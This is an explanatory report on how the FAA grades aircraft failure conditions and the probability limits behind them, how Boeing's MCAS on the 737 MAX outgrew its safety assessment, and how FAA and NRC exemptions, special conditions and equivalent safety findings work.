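The applicant grades the severity of failure conditions rather than of broken parts. A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it, whatever combination of failures or errors caused it. The loss of all airspeed displays is one failure condition, whether the cause is ice, a wiring fault or a software error. The advisory circular that accompanies the rule, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), matches each grade to a probability limit as follows.

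| Grade | Typical effects | Permitted probability | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the pilots, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the pilots, distress and possibly injuries among passengers | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, pilots too overloaded to be relied on, serious or fatal injuries to a small number of other people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ |
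| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ |

Failures with no effect on safety, such as a dead entertainment screen, have no probability limit. Applicants do not have to calculate a probability for minor failures.

The regulations define the limits only in words, and the numbers come from guidance. An "extremely improbable" condition is one that nobody expects to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of the type. If a manufacturer builds 5,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 300 million hours. Over that time, a failure condition at the major limit would occur on average about 3,000 times, one at the hazardous limit about 30 times, and one at the catastrophic limit about 0.3 times. The limits are approximate, and the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic conditions.

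### Where 10⁻⁹ comes from

The figure goes back to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and blamed roughly 10% of them on aircraft systems. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ accidents per hour × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems

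10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each

The division was made for convenience, because without it nobody could tell whether a design met the overall target until engineers had analysed every system and added up the results. The older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, says the number 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a different account of the first step. It says that systems caused about four accidents per ten million hours, and that the target of one was meant as an improvement.

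The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. Its first circular on the subject, *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), explained that aircraft systems had become so complex that engineers sometimes could not judge the effects of failures from conventional tests and past experience.

None of the inputs was precise, and some are now out of date. A modern aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, all at the limit, would have three times the original target rate. Flying has also become safer, so the original allowance for systems alone would now equal about half the rate of fatal airliner crashes from all causes. That rate has recently been one per 2.5 to 3 million flights, or about two per ten million hours if flights average two hours. The FAA says that the limits are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because the aircraft designed under them have been acceptably safe. That is a reasonable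 defence of the method as a whole, but it does not show that 10⁻⁹ is the right number.

### From the list of hazards to the final assessment

The process starts early in the design with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and each system must do, then ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. For airspeed, they would consider the loss of one display, the loss of all displays, and a wrong reading without a warning. They grade each failure condition by severity. They also consider failures in combination, because several that are minor or major individually can be catastrophic together.

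In the preliminary system safety assessment, engineers check whether the proposed design could meet the probability limits for its failures. They may decide that a function needs two separate channels, for example, and set a maximum failure rate for each. They often use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition back to the events that could cause it. Once the design is complete, they repeat the analysis in the final system safety assessment, using the actual equipment, failure data and test results. The manufacturer then reviews the assessments of all the systems together.

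The amount of work needed to show compliance depends on the severity of the failure condition. For a minor condition, a review of the design and installation is usually enough. For a major one, the applicant can often point to a similar system with a good service record. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally require a detailed analysis with calculated probabilities, although engineering judgment may be enough for very simple, conventional equipment.

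In addition to the probability requirement, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. A manufacturer that calculates a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ for a valve still cannot let the aircraft depend on that valve alone. Manufacturers usually meet this rule through redundancy, a second means of performing the function. The FAA excuses only failures so implausible that any experienced person would dismiss them, and the applicant cannot use a probability calculation to argue this. The rule therefore protects against errors in the probability calculations.

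Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. A programming mistake is present from the start and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise, so it has no failure rate comparable to a valve's. Complex systems also have too many possible states to test. The FAA instead accepts development assurance, a disciplined process for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing software, which is more rigorous when a possible failure would be more severe.

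The industry standard, DO-178, has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. At Level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Meeting these requirements makes mistakes less likely, but it does not show that the software meets a limit of 10⁻⁹.

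### A fault tree with two sensors

Suppose a flight-control computer gets airspeed readings from two sensors and works as long as at least one of them does. Losing both would be catastrophic. Each sensor fails on average once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour). The average flight lasts two hours, and before every take-off the computer confirms that both sensors work.

The top event of the fault tree is "both readings lost". Below it is an AND gate, which means the event occurs only if sensor A and sensor B both fail. If the two failures are independent, their probabilities multiply. Each sensor has a 2 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing during a flight, so the chance of losing both is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. This is one-fifth of the maximum allowed.

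Now suppose sensor B can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours. Engineers commonly approximate the chance of such a hidden, or latent, failure as the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks, which here gives 10⁻². Multiplying this by sensor A's failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour gives a combined rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 times the limit. The mechanics would have to check sensor B every ten hours to bring the combined rate down to 10⁻⁹.

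A shared cause does similar damage even if every failure is obvious. Suppose that one sensor failure in 100 comes from something that disables both sensors, such as ice or the same maintenance mistake. The tree now needs an OR gate, because either two separate failures or one shared cause would be enough, and the probabilities add:

2 × 10⁻¹⁰ + (10⁻⁵ × 0.01) ≈ 10⁻⁷ per hour

This probability is about 500 times the result of multiplying the individual sensors' failure probabilities. Adding a third identical sensor would hardly help, since the same ice could block all three. To meet the limit, shared causes would have to account for fewer than about one sensor failure in 10,000.

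The FAA counts failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, rather than relying on the applicant to estimate that fraction. This design would therefore violate the prohibition regardless of the calculated rate. Applicants look for shared causes by examining equipment installed close together, considering outside events such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres, and checking for mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect every copy of a part. Engineers can then guard against the causes they have thought of, but only those, by separating the wiring, using different power supplies or choosing sensors of different designs.

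### Why testing cannot prove the limit

Suppose engineers run a system for n hours and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p per hour, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, they need enough hours to make that chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which for small p gives n ≥ 3/p approximately

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. A flight-test programme with 3,000 failure-free hours can only support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 hours. Supporting a claim that the rate is below the major limit takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which about 34 aircraft could accumulate by flying non-stop for a year. The catastrophic limit takes three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of non-stop flying by one aircraft. Even the imaginary fleet of 5,000 aircraft would fly only a tenth of that in its whole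 life.

Service experience can discredit a calculation much sooner. If a failure condition with a supposed rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour occurs in the first million hours, the analysis is probably wrong, because at that rate the chance of it happening so early is only about one in a thousand.

Engineers can measure the failure rates of individual sensors because those failures are fairly common. They calculate the much lower rate for the whole system by multiplying the individual rates, which assumes that the sensors fail independently. That assumption is hard to test, because showing that fewer than one sensor failure in 10,000 has a shared cause would take about 30,000 recorded failures with no shared causes among them.

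Other inputs can be just as uncertain. The circular lists probabilities that applicants may use for outside conditions. For the chance that a flight meets conditions requiring a stall warning, it gives both 10⁻², from in-service observation, and 4 × 10⁻⁶, from a later Dutch study, a 2,500-fold difference. The FAA therefore treats the calculation as a supplement to engineering judgment, and a result below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience suggests that the failure condition can occur.

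### The grade is a judgment

Reclassifying a failure condition from catastrophic to major raises its permitted rate 10,000-fold and removes the rule that no single failure may cause it. The applicant proposes the classification and so helps choose its own criterion, although the FAA must agree.

The choice often depends on what the pilots will do. Under the circular, an applicant may assume that the pilots will correct a problem if they can recognise it and the response does not require exceptional skill or too much work. The applicant should check, with help from pilots and human factors specialists and simulator tests if necessary, that the warning will appear and that pilots will notice it in time to act. It should also consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. Once the applicant has justified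 the assumption, the analysis can treat the correct response as certain.

Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and is classified as major on the assumption that the pilots respond correctly. That rate meets the limit for major failures. But if one crew in 100 responds wrongly and crashes, the rate of catastrophic outcomes is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 100 times the limit for catastrophic failures. Boeing's classification of MCAS, the 737 MAX software, depended on a similar assumption about pilot response.

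Testing the assumed pilot response with ordinary crews who do not know what is coming is a better safeguard than giving pilots no credit or inventing an error rate, particularly when a lower severity grade depends on that assumption. Pilots handle many failures safely, so giving them no credit would be unrealistic, and an invented error rate could be worse than none.

The boundary between hazardous and catastrophic is also open to interpretation. When the FAA revised the rule, Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA declined, partly to stay consistent with European guidance. It had proposed defining the "small number" of deaths in the hazardous grade as one, but dropped the definition after manufacturers objected. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) notes that applicants had interpreted the term differently depending on aircraft and fleet size, and says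 the agency will continue to accept this.

### What changed in 2024

The revised rule took effect on 26 September 2024. The old version had only two levels of probability, with everything between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ counting as "improbable", so it set the same limit for a failure that overwhelmed the pilots as for one that made their work harder. The new rule gives hazardous conditions their own level, as manufacturers already did. It also restores the explicit prohibition on single failures with catastrophic results. The FAA had accidentally deleted it in 1970, but the industry had continued to follow it.

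The largest change concerns latent failures, which go undetected when they occur. A design can meet an average probability of 10⁻⁹ even if some aircraft fly for long periods one failure away from disaster. Applicants must now eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise minimize how long they go undetected, unless the design would meet its limits even with the latent failure already present.

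Stricter conditions apply when two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The applicant must show that further protection is impractical, that the risk of catastrophe after a hidden failure is no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour, and that the probability of the hidden failure is at most one in 1,000. In one FAA example, a pair of failures has a combined probability of 10⁻⁹ but does not comply because the hidden failure has a probability of four in 1,000.

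The FAA illustrates the problem with the 1991 crash of a Lauda Air Boeing 767, whose thrust reverser deployed in flight. The agency later required a third lock on the reversers, so that a deployment in flight would take three failures rather than two. It had proposed applying the one-in-1,000 limit to every significant latent failure, but the electronics manufacturer Garmin objected that this would be burdensome where several other failures would also have to occur. The FAA kept the broader limit only as guidance.

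An aircraft's mandatory limitations must now include the maintenance tasks that its safety assessment depends on. The FAA cites the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in January 2000, which killed all 88 people aboard. A poorly lubricated part of the tail controls had worn out.

The revised circular puts more emphasis on documenting assumptions, including pilot response times, as Congress instructed in 2020. The FAA expected the changes to cost manufacturers little because European rules already required most of them. As usual, the changes apply only to designs whose certification basis includes the new rule.

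## How the 737 MAX's MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

Boeing graded an unintended nose-down push by the 737 MAX's MCAS software as a major failure in normal flight. The severity scale permits such a failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and permits a single broken part to cause it. Boeing later gave MCAS about four times as much control over the tail and extended it to lower speeds, but kept the grade. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed.

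### What MCAS was for

Boeing developed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter the MAX's tendency to pitch nose-up. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the problem appeared in the wind-up turn, a certification manoeuvre that takes the aircraft to a high angle of attack. As pilots pulled back on the control column, its resistance slackened, but the FAA requires a smooth transition. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem.

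Two parts of the tail control an airliner's pitch. The pilot's control column moves the elevators, which are hinged panels at the back. The horizontal stabilizer, the larger part, is a small wing that tilts as a whole. Pilots trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabilizer with electric switches until the aircraft holds its attitude without a constant push or pull on the column. MCAS tilted the stabilizer automatically to bring the nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this was a new use of the stabilizer, since MCAS was meant to change how the column felt rather than to trim the aircraft. If the stabilizer tilts far enough, it can overpower the elevators.

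The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, took part in the foreign investigations of both crashes. Its chairman, Sumwalt (2019), told the Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* that MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It started when the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on speed, and moved the stabilizer back once the angle fell. Pilots could stop or reverse it with their trim switches, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

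### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing originally meant MCAS to act only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet. It would activate only when the aircraft exceeded thresholds for both angle of attack and G-force, the load that a tight turn puts on the aircraft. MCAS could then move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, a limit recorded in a Boeing requirements document of July 2015.

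Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, the MAX programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief engineer, Michael Teal, approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. The version that Boeing delivered no longer needed a high G-force, so a false angle-of-attack reading was enough to activate it.

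The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, and MCAS could activate repeatedly. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft. When asked about this, one Boeing engineer replied that it was not a safety matter, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up badly out of trim. Another wrongly assured colleagues that MCAS would shut down at once if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty.

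A meeting on 22 June settled both questions. Boeing would raise the angle at which MCAS started, which made trimming easier in the test manoeuvre. The participants saw no need to redesign MCAS for a false high reading, because other systems would also react to the reading and the effect of MCAS was "small in comparison". They also decided against further flight tests.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether this left MCAS vulnerable to a single sensor failure. The engineer was an authorized representative, an employee who acts for the FAA in certification work. The House committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

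Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker based on the 767. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. The tanker's pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column.

### The grades and the pilots they assumed

Boeing's functional hazard assessment considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabilizer when it should not. Boeing graded this failure as major in the normal flight envelope, the range of conditions that airline flights routinely meet, and as hazardous in the wider operational envelope, which includes manoeuvres such as the wind-up turn.

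Suppose an angle-of-attack sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 hours. In normal flight, the resulting MCAS failure would just meet the limit for a major condition, 10⁻⁵ per hour. The limit for a hazardous condition is 10⁻⁷ per hour, but here it applies only to failures outside the normal flight envelope. If the aircraft spends one-thousandth of its flying time there, the combined rate is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, so a design with one sensor still meets the limit.

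Grading an MCAS malfunction as hazardous in normal flight would have changed the result, because the sensor's failure rate would then have been 100 times the limit. If the malfunction had been graded catastrophic, the design could not have relied on a single sensor, however reliable it was.

The grades depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing told the NTSB that it had assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and immediately trim away the extra force on the column. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off the electric trim. These assumptions were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

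According to the House committee, Boeing expected pilots to respond within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for studies supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times and found none. It also noted that pilots in real accidents had sometimes taken much longer.

Boeing checked its assumptions in a flight simulator, but Sumwalt reported that the tests simulated only the stabilizer's movement and not the sensor failure that would cause it. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. In a real aircraft, a false high reading from the sensor would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and trigger messages that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. Boeing's tests therefore did not measure how long pilots would take to find the right procedure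 when faced with several competing warnings.

Even the simpler tests had shown that a pilot could react too slowly. In November 2012 two Boeing pilots tried a simulated stabilizer runaway during a wind-up turn. The stabilizer kept moving until the pilot reacted. One responded in about four seconds with a colleague's help. The other took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", because by then nothing could stop the aircraft from overspeeding. An engineer asked the pilots whether to grade the failure as hazardous, relying on crew training, or as catastrophic, since some crews might not recognise it in time, and Boeing chose hazardous.

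The slow reaction was direct evidence against an assumption the grade depended on, and Boeing should have tested more crews. One slow reaction in a demanding manoeuvre does not prove that airline pilots would usually be slow in normal flight. But the result became more relevant once MCAS could activate repeatedly, because a series of limited movements can have much the same effect as one unlimited movement.

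Boeing reconsidered the grade after the 2016 redesign. Its pilots evaluated the stronger version in a motion simulator, and the company decided that the grade had not changed. However, the safety analysis that the NTSB later reviewed still omitted the other warnings that a failed sensor would cause. The limit for a major failure had stayed the same, so MCAS would have faced a tighter limit only under a worse grade. No rule required Boeing to gather new evidence about pilots before applying the old grade to a much more powerful function.

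### What reached the FAA

The chief engineer later told the House committee that changing MCAS would require updating the certification plans.

| Document | What happened |
|---|---|
| Boeing's internal requirements sheets for MCAS | The March 2016 version gave the new limit of 2.5 degrees. Six versions from 2015 to 2018 mentioned the catastrophic result of a slow reaction, but Boeing found no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. |
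| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | Boeing did not update them to describe the low-speed expansion. |
| Safety analysis for the stabilizer | The FAA had kept this for its own approval. It accepted a revision in December 2016 and delegated approval to Boeing. |
| Safety analysis for the automatic flight controls | The FAA rejected a revision in January 2017 because it needed corrections, and delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. |
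| Reasons for accepting repeated activation | Boeing recorded them in an email in June 2016 but not in the formal certification documents. |
| Pilots' operations manual | The FAA agreed on 30 March 2016 that Boeing could remove MCAS from it. |
| FAA issue papers | The project produced 88, none of them specifically about MCAS. |

FAA offices had different information about MCAS. The Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle dealt with pilot training and manuals. About three hours after Boeing's leaders approved the MCAS redesign, the company's chief technical pilot emailed an official in the group to ask that MCAS be removed from the manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign.

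Boeing says that it told the FAA many times about MCAS's expansion to low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the new version operate during certification flights. The agency's technical staff could have questioned the hazard grade, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that they could not have learned from the certification documents how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

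Delegation made it less likely that anyone would connect these facts. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. At least four authorized representatives had prepared, reviewed, approved or received the sheets describing the slow reaction. The House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

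### How the two accidents tested the assumptions

On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off from Jakarta, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS activated again. MCAS stopped for nearly two minutes while the flaps were out again, then activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few activations before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

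A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They also countered several activations before the captain switched off the electric trim. He then switched it back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. This supports Boeing's view that a crew could control the failure, but not its assumption that pilots would recognise it immediately.

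On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The captain only partly countered the first MCAS activation. The flight data suggest that the crew switched off the electric trim after the second activation, as the runaway stabilizer procedure requires. But the stabilizer was still tilted nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The data also suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people aboard died.

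Sumwalt concluded that the pilots on all three flights had responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. The Ethiopian flight also raised doubts about the procedure itself, since switching off the electric trim leaves the stabilizer where MCAS has moved it.

When the Indonesian investigators tested MCAS in a simulator, two activations that the pilot did not counter made the control column too heavy to move. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one.

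### Where the investigations differ

Boeing maintains that it did not hide MCAS. It told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to American and foreign regulators and described it as new. Its chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, said the company had left MCAS out of the manuals to avoid giving pilots more information than was useful.

The committee's staff put more weight on the minutes of a 2013 meeting. Boeing employees had worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, which would have been expensive for airlines. The employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, which already adjusted the stabilizer automatically. One of Boeing's authorized representatives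 approved the plan. The staff concluded that it was difficult to know whether Boeing had deliberately deceived anyone or used poor judgment.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing's early briefings contained limited information and presented MCAS as a modification that would rarely activate. As a result, the FAA did not make it a focus of the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put more of the blame on the process, in which separate groups received fragments of information. It believed that fully informed FAA staff would probably have required an issue paper, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

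The Indonesian investigators criticised the reliance on one sensor and the missing information in the manuals. They reasoned that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for the speed trim system, although MCAS moves the stabilizer faster. The FAA office that oversees Boeing drafted its own review in February 2019. The office acknowledged gaps in what Boeing had provided but identified no "noncompliances", and the FAA never finalised the review.

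These accounts disagree more about what most needed fixing than about the facts. Boeing is right that the FAA knew MCAS existed, but to judge its hazard grade, an engineer also needs to know how powerful it is, what inputs it uses and what a false reading would cause. The 2013 minutes also make it hard to accept that Boeing left MCAS out of the manuals only to spare pilots needless detail.

Even if Boeing had disclosed all the correct figures, an official could have accepted the same grade, because Boeing's assumptions about pilots matched the FAA's guidance. The NTSB's recommendations are therefore the most useful for future designs. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every warning that might accompany a failure, and to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

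### The redesign and the 2020 law

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020 with new software. MCAS now compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle rises too high, and it can no longer overpower a pilot pulling on the column. These changes bring it much closer to the tanker's version. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had tried to avoid, and the manuals now describe MCAS.

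The NTSB warned in 2019 that repairing one aircraft would not change the process that had approved it. Congress addressed that process in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers of transport aircraft to tell the FAA about the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that changes the flight path without a command from the pilots. They must also report any later change that would materially alter this information. Manuals must describe these systems and explain how to respond when they fail. The FAA must check at several set points during certification whether a system has changed enough to count as novel.

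The act also bars the FAA from delegating findings on a critical design feature until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour behind those findings. The FAA must also approve the individuals who act for it inside a manufacturer.

The disclosure requirement would have covered MCAS regardless of how severe its failure was rated, because the requirement applies to what a system does. The limit on delegation is weaker because it defines a critical feature mainly as one whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. A company that wrongly rates a failure as only major could therefore avoid the check most likely to expose the mistake.

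The FAA has carried out parts of the act through new rules and guidance, including its 2024 changes to system safety assessments. Another 2024 rule requires the main aircraft manufacturers to have a safety management system by May 2027. Such a system is a formal process for finding and controlling hazards across the company.

An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members, for example over pay. The new disclosure rules will not work well if the employees who know about a change are afraid to report it.

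### The criminal case

The criminal case concerned what Boeing had told the FAA, not whether MCAS was badly designed. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the agency about the changes to MCAS. The same day, it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which Boeing admitted responsibility and could avoid trial by meeting certain conditions. The department separately prosecuted the former chief technical pilot, whom a jury acquitted in March 2022.

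According to the Department of Justice's public record of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department found in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement instead, and the judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025.

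The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the deal would cost Boeing another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive*, prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit the company and leave it with no further punishment. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the deal. Thirty-one other families asked an appeals court to revive the case.

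The Fifth Circuit refused the families' request on 31 March 2026. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because the agreement had stopped binding anyone once Boeing breached it. The court also found that prosecutors had adequately consulted the families about the 2025 agreement, and that it had no power to review the dismissal. The families' lawyer objected in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now said it came too late.

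The court declined to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can bring the charge again only if Boeing breaches the 2025 agreement. Civil claims continued, and in August *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reported that Boeing had admitted in open court that it was fully responsible for the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

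## Exemptions, special conditions and equivalent safety findings

The FAA certified the 737 MAX without an issue paper on MCAS, so it never formally asked whether the existing rules suited that kind of software. When a regulator notices that the rules don't fit a design, it can depart from them in several ways. An exemption excuses the applicant from a rule. A special condition adds a requirement that the rules lack. An equivalent level of safety finding accepts a design that does not literally comply with a rule but is just as safe by other means.

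The FAA has separate procedures for exemptions, special conditions and equivalent safety findings. The NRC has no general counterpart to the equivalent safety finding, so a reactor owner that achieves a regulation's purpose by a different method usually needs an exemption, just like an owner that wants to be excused from the regulation altogether.

### The NRC's test for exemptions

The NRC's test is in 10 CFR 50.12. Under the text in eCFR's *Specific exemptions*, an exemption must be lawful, must not present an undue risk to public health and safety, and must be consistent with the country's defense and security. The NRC also requires at least one of six special circumstances:

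- Applying the rule would conflict with another NRC requirement.
- Applying the rule would not serve its underlying purpose, or is not necessary to achieve it.
- Compliance would cause undue hardship, or would cost far more than the NRC contemplated when it adopted the rule or than similar owners have to pay.
- The exemption would benefit public health and safety enough to make up for any loss of safety.
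- The exemption would be temporary, and the owner has tried in good faith to comply.
- Some other important circumstance, which the NRC did not consider when it adopted the rule, puts an exemption in the public interest.

If the owner relies only on the last of these, the NRC's executive director must consult the commissioners before the agency can grant the exemption.

Suppose a rule requires a three-hour fire barrier between two sets of cables, but at one plant the cables run through a concrete room with almost nothing combustible in it. The owner could argue that the barrier is not necessary to achieve the rule's purpose. An owner who objected only to the cost would have to show that it was far above what the NRC expected or what other plants pay, and that the plant posed no undue risk without the barrier.

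The "no undue risk" test allows a plant to be somewhat less safe than it would be under the rule, provided that the remaining level of safety is acceptable. The NRC kept the requirement for special circumstances in Part 53, its new licensing route (Code of Federal Regulations, *Specific exemptions*), though its July 2026 proposal would let applicants depart from some criteria without them. Owners can apply at any stage, and the NRC granted exemptions for the Vogtle reactors in Georgia while they were under construction.

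### The FAA's three procedures

A company that wants an exemption petitions the FAA under Part 11 of 14 CFR. The FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ* tells petitioners to explain how the exemption would benefit the public as a whole. They must also explain why it would not adversely affect safety, or how it would provide at least as much safety as the rule. On paper, this is a stricter safety test than the NRC's. According to *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2023) from ARSA, the trade association for aircraft repair stations, the FAA normally publishes a summary of the petition and asks for comments. It can skip this step for good cause, for example if it has already granted an identical request.

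The FAA issues special conditions under section 21.16 when a novel or unusual design feature makes the airworthiness standards inadequate or inappropriate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What is a special condition?* classes a special condition as a regulation, so it is as binding as any other rule in the certification basis. If the manufacturer later adds another model with the same feature to the type certificate, the condition applies to that model too, as the FAA's *Airworthiness standards* explains in a notice about a small jet.

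The FAA makes equivalent safety findings under section 21.21. The current text, which ARSA (2024) reproduces, lets the FAA certify a design that fails to meet some provisions if those provisions "are compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety". The FAA sets out its reasoning in a memorandum that identifies the rule and the compensating features and explains why those features are sufficient.

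Some of these memoranda concern the cabin altitude warning, which must alert pilots when the cabin pressure falls below that at 10,000 feet. The airport at La Paz, Bolivia, is above 13,000 feet. The cabin has to match the outside pressure before anyone can open the doors, so the warning would go off on every normal landing there. The FAA has let manufacturers raise the setting for take-offs and landings at such airports. Typical compensating features are a message that the setting has changed, a means of returning it to 10,000 feet for the rest of the flight, and instructions for pilots to use oxygen. These features address the danger behind the rule, which is that pilots may lose consciousness before they notice the cabin losing pressure.

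| | NRC exemption (10 CFR 50.12) | FAA exemption (14 CFR Part 11) | FAA special condition (14 CFR 21.16) | FAA equivalent safety finding (14 CFR 21.21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Excuses the owner from a rule | Excuses the company from a rule | Adds a rule for one design | Accepts other features in place of literal compliance |
| Test | No undue risk, and a special circumstance | Public benefit, and no adverse effect on safety or an equal level of safety | A novel or unusual feature that existing standards do not adequately cover | Other factors compensate for the non-compliance |
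| Who decides | Usually NRC staff | FAA | FAA, with the applicant taking part | FAA, on the applicant's proposal |
| Public comment | Not required by section 50.12, but environmental rules may call for it | Normally invited | Normally invited | Not normally invited |
| What the agency publishes | The exemption and the reasons for it | A summary of the petition, and the decision | The proposed and final conditions, with reasons | A memorandum, and an entry on the type certificate data sheet |
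| Deadline | Before the owner departs from the rule | Before the company relies on it | Before the type certificate | Before the type certificate |

### The Boeing 787's batteries

Boeing applied for a type certificate for the 787 in March 2003. In September 2004 it told the FAA that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries, which no large airliner had carried as permanent, rechargeable equipment. The FAA found that its battery rules did not cover some of the ways these batteries could fail. According to NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the FAA issued an issue paper in March 2006, proposed special conditions in April 2007 and adopted final ones that September. It certified the aircraft in August 2011, almost four years after setting the criteria.

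One of the nine conditions required the battery's cells to stay at safe temperatures during any foreseeable charging or discharging. Another required a design that ruled out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". This is thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the chemical reactions inside a cell, which then produce more heat.

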